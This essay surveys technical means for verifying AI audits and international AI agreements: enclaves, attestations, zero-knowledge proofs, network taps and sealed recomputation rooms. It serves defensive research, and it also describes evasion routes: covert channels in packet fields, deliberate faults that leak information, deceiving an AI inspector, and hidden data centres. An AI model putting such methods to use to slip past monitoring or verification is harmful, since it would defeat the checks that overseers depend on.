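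The process worked from start to finish and took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Participants spent the other 96 percent of the time writing the computation together and approving it. They wanted less technical detail and something closer to the padlock icon that web browsers show for a secure connection. The trial is useful evidence about flow governance, including how slow it is even when the partners are friendly and the secrets are fake. It is weak evidence about scale, and also about security, because nobody attacked the enclave. Trask and colleagues warn that a large cluster of enclaves might leak details of a model through the timing of messages between chips.

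An audit score is also of little use to the public if the company can deploy a different model afterwards. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that addresses this form of the edit problem. An enclave runs the audit and publishes an attestation that ties the score to hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the model, the test code and the test data. When a customer later uses the model, it runs in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match the audited one. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the audited model and its score. This works only if the company serves its customers from enclaves. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft already sells such a service and publishes which versions of the model, software and standing instructions its attestations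 accept.

### Proofs in place of an auditor

Enclaves leave both sides dependent on a chip maker. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, wanted audits that depend on neither a chip maker nor a human auditor. They argued that companies and users can rarely find an auditor who has the trust of both, understands training in depth, and can keep trade secrets safe. They also rejected MPC, because versions that withstand cheating need enormous communication. They roughly estimated that training an eight-layer image network with MPC could take up to 5 petabytes of traffic and cost $450,000.

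In the ZKAudit method, the company first publishes commitments to its training data and final weights, together with a zero-knowledge proof that training on this data produced these weights. An auditor can then ask the company to compute any function of the data and weights. The company returns the result with a proof that it used the committed data and weights. The company can refuse a request, for example if the function would print the training data.

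Waiwitlikhit and colleagues priced several audits on rented cloud computers. One compared a film's rank in a recommender with the ranks of a random sample of films, to test whether the recommender was suppressing it. This cost $10.59 for an estimate within one percentage point. Checking a set of 1,020 training images for resemblance to a copyrighted picture cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, involved training the recommender twice to measure how a change to its inputs would alter its recommendations.

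These prices are now mainly of historical interest because they apply to small image classifiers and recommenders, not to language models. ZKAudit has two weaknesses unrelated to model size. It reveals the model's architecture, and although its proof ties the weights to the training data, it can't detect poisoned data, meaning training examples manipulated to corrupt the model. One version also relies on a set-up assumption, a public string that is safe if at least one of the more than 75 contributors who helped generate it was honest. Another version needs no such string.

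### The price for a language model

MPC is still very slow for language models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites a speed of about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) for LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. At that speed, one-token answers to the institute's 1,000 questions would take about three and a half days, and written answers would take far longer. Smaller models run faster. In *FuseFSS* (2026), two servers process 128 tokens with the older and much smaller BERT-large in about 3 seconds, but each run needs 2.4 gigabytes of traffic and 37 gigabytes of key material prepared in advance. The security proof also assumes that both servers follow the protocol, which a company and its auditor can hardly take for granted.

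Published estimates of the time needed to produce zero-knowledge proofs differ enormously, partly because people count different things. *DiFR* (2025) calls the overhead prohibitive and repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days to prove, plus 23 days for the commitments. The estimate multiplies the time for one pass through the model by 2,000, as if every token needed its own proof and commitments. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives a much lower figure for the same system, zkLLM. Proving one pass takes 803 seconds but covers 2,048 tokens, or about 0.4 seconds per token, and the company can commit to its weights once and reuse the commitment. Newer systems prove a whole generated answer together. The fastest in the paper's review, from the company Attestable, handles 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter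 model on a single H100.

Xia and colleagues also ran several systems themselves. For one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model, zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long to prove the computation as the chip took to perform it. At that rate, proving the whole model's computation on a 2,048-token text would take about 25 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a shorter time, 388 seconds, for a full run of Llama-2-7B with zkLLM, and proposes a check that takes milliseconds. This faster check gives up some secrecy because its proof contains actual weights and intermediate values along a path through the network.

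An audit needs far fewer proofs than a commercial service. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes how to prove that a committed model reaches a claimed level of performance on text that the auditor chooses. Each proof for a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Proving a thousand such texts for the 13-billion-parameter model would occupy one chip for about 36 hours, which a company could easily afford. The largest commercial models are much bigger, but proving time rose only about eightfold for a hundredfold increase in parameters.

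Proving how a company trained its model takes far longer. Xia and colleagues measured a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a finished model by training only a small added component. Each step took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long to prove as to perform, so a one-second step would take between 1.4 and 3 hours to prove. They also found that the public release of zkLLM they ran did not bind the values of the weights to the statement being proved, and a proof still passed even when only the weights had been changed. An auditor who relied on that software would have no assurance about which model the company had run, even if the underlying mathematics were sound.

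Enclaves add much less overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that H100 chips lost 4 to 8 percent of their speed in confidential mode. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, reported gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent for two models, but they calculated these relative to the slower, confidential speed. Relative to the normal speed, the losses were 15 and 17 percent. On Nvidia's newer B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured losses of 1 to 3 percent with well-tuned software and 30 to 40 percent with standard software. Most of the avoidable loss came from encrypting the instructions to the chip one at a time. In a synthetic test, sending each step's instructions as a single package cut the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent. Training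 on eight chips lost 10 to 13 percent because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data.

The *Attestable Audits* prototype was much more expensive, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, because it ran on ordinary processors. The same model cost $0.12 on a graphics chip and $2.61 on ordinary processors without an enclave, so the enclave only about doubled the price.

None of these speed tests shows that an enclave keeps data secret. Asad and Grunseid explicitly assume that it does, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, which checks start-up software, switched off. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from several makers, so that people can rely on the attestation from a maker they trust. This would make a false score harder to pass off, but it would also put the weights and the questions on every chip used, and a flaw in any one design could then expose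 them.

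## Verifying AI development and compute use between rivals

A company and an auditor in the same country can go to court if an enclave fails them. The United States and China have no court above them, and each has reason to suspect that the other's intelligence services have tampered with the chips. Researchers nevertheless argue that one state, the prover, could show another, the verifier, that its AI work complies with an agreement without revealing its models, data or code. The argument has four premises:

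1. States won't accept costly limits on AI unless they can check that their rivals comply.
2. The evidence of compliance is secret.
3. No intermediary is acceptable to both sides.
4. A technical system can take the intermediary's place.

Rivals have reason to check each other's compliance because a state that holds back alone may fall behind, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. But governments still sign agreements that nobody can check. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, and Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. According to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, the two countries are also pursuing a formal dialogue and an emergency channel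 for AI incidents, despite the mistrust that Lim and Kok (2026) describe in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. These promises require little of either government. When a limit would be burdensome, governments may leave out whatever is hard to check. The 1963 nuclear test ban, for example, excluded underground tests, the category that required intrusive verification, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

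Some of the evidence isn't secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often replace advanced technology, since inspectors can count chips and install cameras. They also suggest wiring 128 chips tightly together but giving the group an outside connection that is fast enough for text and too slow for gradients, the large numerical updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could then establish, without seeing any code, that these chips couldn't be used efficiently in a large training run. Secrecy matters more when a rule concerns which model ran or what it did. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft, that totals such as training compute reveal little about compliance with such rules.

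Rivals that can't find an intermediary might also build one. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard. Agreed programs there would examine data that neither side could read. This would put many secrets in one place, and Cankaya would rather examine them inside the prover's own facilities. States that refuse to show their secrets to an international organisation may still let it run inspections, store commitments and settle disputes.

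The most doubtful part of the argument is that technology can do the rest. Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, from chip features and network monitors to whistleblowers and spies, but expect cheaters to find ways around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity.

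### The ideal functionality

A trusted third party would need only a short program:

- The prover submits a complete record of every workload, or job, that its AI chips ran, with the models, code and data.
- Both sides submit the rules they have agreed on.
- The program checks each workload against the rules and tells both sides "compliant" or "violation", and nothing else.

The hard part is making sure the record is complete and true. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks, and this program performs only one, testing declared models, data and code against the rules. Somebody must also establish that the declared jobs ran as described, that known data centres ran nothing else, and that no hidden data centres exist. Otherwise the prover can submit a false record, just as company B could report 1 instead of 7.

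### Cankaya's design

Cankaya assumes that the prover and the verifier are hostile states, each working with all of its own companies. The system has to fit existing AI hardware and work without any digital chip that both sides must trust.

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot in the prover's data centre. The chips that answer it belong to a group that is allowed to connect to the outside only through network taps, which are devices that copy traffic. The tap hashes the question, the answer and everything else on the link, and sends the hashes to the verifier. Each hash commits the prover to the traffic, which stays hidden as long as it is too varied to guess. The prover stores the original traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which job.

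The verifier relies on the tap, but the prover needs assurance that the tap sends only hashes. A splitter made of fused glass fibres gives the prover a copy of the tap's output, and the prover recalculates the hashes. The prover's equipment then retransmits the signal, which removes anything hidden in its timing or in the light itself. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the hashes arrived unchanged. A dishonest prover might hide messages in the spare fields of network packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes overwriting these fields with random numbers that the two sides generate with a coin-flip protocol.

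Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to a sealed room in the prover's data centre. The prover must supply the matching traffic or fail the check. The room contains at least three small computing clusters from different supply chains. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Each cluster reconstructs the job, runs the model again, compares the result with the recorded answer and checks the job against the rules. A cluster can run the heavy calculation on a fast, untrusted chip, as long as it doesn't send that chip the expected answer.

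The results should match exactly, because a cheat could hide information in small discrepancies. Chips round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. The prover therefore has to record details such as the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated this kind of replay for Qwen3 4B, a small language model.

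A verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree. Either side's cluster alone can block a verdict but can't forge one. This is much like security with abort, except that a disagreement triggers an investigation. The design is weaker than MPC in one important respect, because the verifier's cluster reads the prover's secrets, and only physical barriers and controls on outgoing signals keep them in the room. Cankaya would replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs if these become practical.

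Engineers have begun to test parts of such systems. Amodo, a hardware firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification devices and publishes the results, including failures. These trials are far smaller than the data centres of 100,000 chips or more for which Cankaya and colleagues designed their tap.

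### Cheats who fear being caught

The design aims to deter cheating rather than make it impossible. Cankaya assumes a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. If *q* is the probability of detection, *L* the loss from being caught and *G* the gain from cheating, the adversary is deterred when *q* × *L* is greater than *G*. If the loss is five times the gain, any detection probability above 20 percent is enough. The assumption is least convincing for a state that expects cheating to bring a decisive lead, because there may be no penalty large enough to deter it.

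Random sampling can make detection very likely. Suppose that the prover runs 5,000 illicit jobs among millions of others, and the verifier checks 0.1 percent of all jobs. The probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

This holds if the samples are independent and the clusters detect every violation in them. If they detect only one in ten, the probability falls to about 39 percent.

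Cankaya notes that the number of checks needed to limit the *share* of illicit jobs doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. About 3,000 clean checks give 95 percent confidence that no more than 0.1 percent of jobs broke the rules. But Cankaya's example fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so that limit still leaves room for 17 million illicit ones. To have a 99.3 percent chance of catching at least one of 5,000 illicit requests, the verifier would have to check 17 million requests a day. Sampling therefore works much better against a violation that takes a vast number of jobs, such as a large covert training effort, than against a few dangerous requests.

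With an error rate of one in a million, 17 million checks a day would also produce about 17 false alarms. Cankaya notes that a mismatch might come from a cosmic ray or a software mistake as well as from cheating. The agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let cheaters explain away real violations. The two sides would need to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance how to escalate an investigation. Cankaya leaves the details open.

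A deliberate fault can also leak a secret. The verifier could program its cluster to give a wrong answer whenever the model under examination has more than a trillion parameters. The clusters would then disagree and no verdict would leave the room, but the missing verdict would give the verifier information about the model's size. With ten such checks, the verifier could distinguish 1,024 possibilities, as it could with the ten threshold questions to a trusted third party. Cankaya proposes a limit on faults, beyond which the prover may suspect an attack. Because the limit must allow for real accidents, the verifier could still learn something by causing a few faults.

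All of this depends on physical inspection. Guards or sensors would monitor who enters the data centre, what they touch, and whether the servers emit unusual radio signals or sound. Both sides would inspect random samples of the splitters and other analogue parts, in a laboratory if necessary. These parts and the guarded building serve as the set-up assumption that two distrustful parties need. Cankaya argues that people can check a piece of glass much more reliably than a chip, but how to install and power the equipment remains unsolved.

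### Hardware that both sides trust

Other researchers hope to build a processor that both states can trust. In proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), a secure processor oversees an AI chip, and an enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart explain that the processor could check the chip's memory against the declared job or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

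The processor could monitor the work more directly than taps at the edge of a data centre can, and it could stop a forbidden job before it finished, whereas Cankaya's system finds violations afterwards. The power to stop jobs is itself a risk, and Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

Cankaya's main objection is that nobody can prove a complex chip is free of sabotage. Researchers have made a malicious change to a chip without adding components, by altering its dopants, the impurities that control how its transistors behave. The change was hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both rivals can trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

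Harack and colleagues share these doubts about adding new mechanisms to leading AI chips, but they think that rivals could jointly manufacture simpler devices in older factories. They also see promise in the enclaves that some AI chips already contain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that these enclaves need more research before regulators can rely on them for this purpose. Cankaya's objection seems decisive for a device as complex as an AI chip, but less so for a small processor that does one task. Cankaya's alternative is also politically difficult, because a country must admit a rival's equipment and inspectors to its most sensitive data centres.

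### Questions too vague to program

A computer can easily check whether a model is on an approved list, but it is much harder to write an exact program that decides whether someone used the model for a covert influence campaign. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving such questions to a capable AI model, which would act as the trusted third party.

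In one example from Shumailov and colleagues, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely, and the business wants to protect its code. They agree on a model and a question, and the model examines the system but can answer only "yes" or "no". The model must keep no memory of what it reads, information must flow only along routes that both sides can verify, and the model must be capable and trustworthy enough for the task. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are heuristic and weaker than cryptographic proofs. A question in ordinary language may not correspond to any precise function, so nobody can prove that the model computes the right one.

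In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right only 35 percent of the time on a classic puzzle, checking whether a colouring of a network gave neighbouring points different colours. That model is now old, and a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle perfectly. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well current models would judge vague questions, which are harder to test because experts may disagree about the right answer.

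A 2026 open-source prototype called "auditor in a box" implements the idea by running an open-weight model in a secure enclave. The two sides first sign a plan that fixes the inputs, code, prompts and permitted output. They then send encrypted data to the enclave, whose attestation shows that it is running the agreed software. Ordinary code can limit the output to one bit, and this limit holds even if one side uses its data to trick the model, as long as the enclave works.

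If the model wrongly flags a company, the company can appeal by submitting more evidence or a better question, which the enclave evaluates under prompts that both sides have signed. A dishonest company could keep submitting appeals until one succeeded, so the developers propose a public log that includes failed appeals.

The prototype's answers are only as reliable as its model and its enclave. Anyone can download an open model and practise deceiving it in private. A closed model would make this harder, but a side that distrusted its maker would have to worry that false alarms were being used to send signals. The enclave may leak information through side channels, and Shumailov and colleagues note that the enclaves on H100 and H200 chips lack the memory protection found on ordinary processors. Cankaya's sealed room could run similar AI inspectors without relying on one enclave, but the inspectors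 could still make mistakes or be deceived.

### Undeclared jobs and hidden data centres

Even a perfect check of declared jobs can't rule out undeclared ones. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps at the edge of a data centre don't directly prevent a secret job, though they make it harder to get the results out. A cheat might still send data by radio or along power lines, and Cankaya hopes to keep such channels below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but sending a page of text would take less than half a minute.

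The verifier could also look for secret jobs by filling the chips' memory with random data and asking for random pieces back, which would leave little room for anything else. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred chips, and hours for their storage drives. Scher and Thiergart also discuss compute accounting, in which the prover shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier can account for 6.8 million, the remaining 400,000 could still run about 550 chips all month.

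AI companies that want to slow down together face a similar problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. Unless somebody can check such steps, competitors have to trust that they were taken. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing and publish how much goes to improving capabilities. They admit that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing, a company with 200,000 chips could still hide the equivalent of 12,000.

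No device in a known data centre can detect a hidden one, and Cankaya and colleagues exclude this problem from their design. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret buildings, because relatively few companies make advanced chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of training and enforce the limits by tracking chips. Inspectors would first have to find the chips already in circulation. Better methods of distributed training could also let many small sites work together as one large data centre, and more efficient algorithms would let a smaller hidden stock of chips break the agreement. Baker and colleagues would add whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, whose effectiveness they consider unclear.
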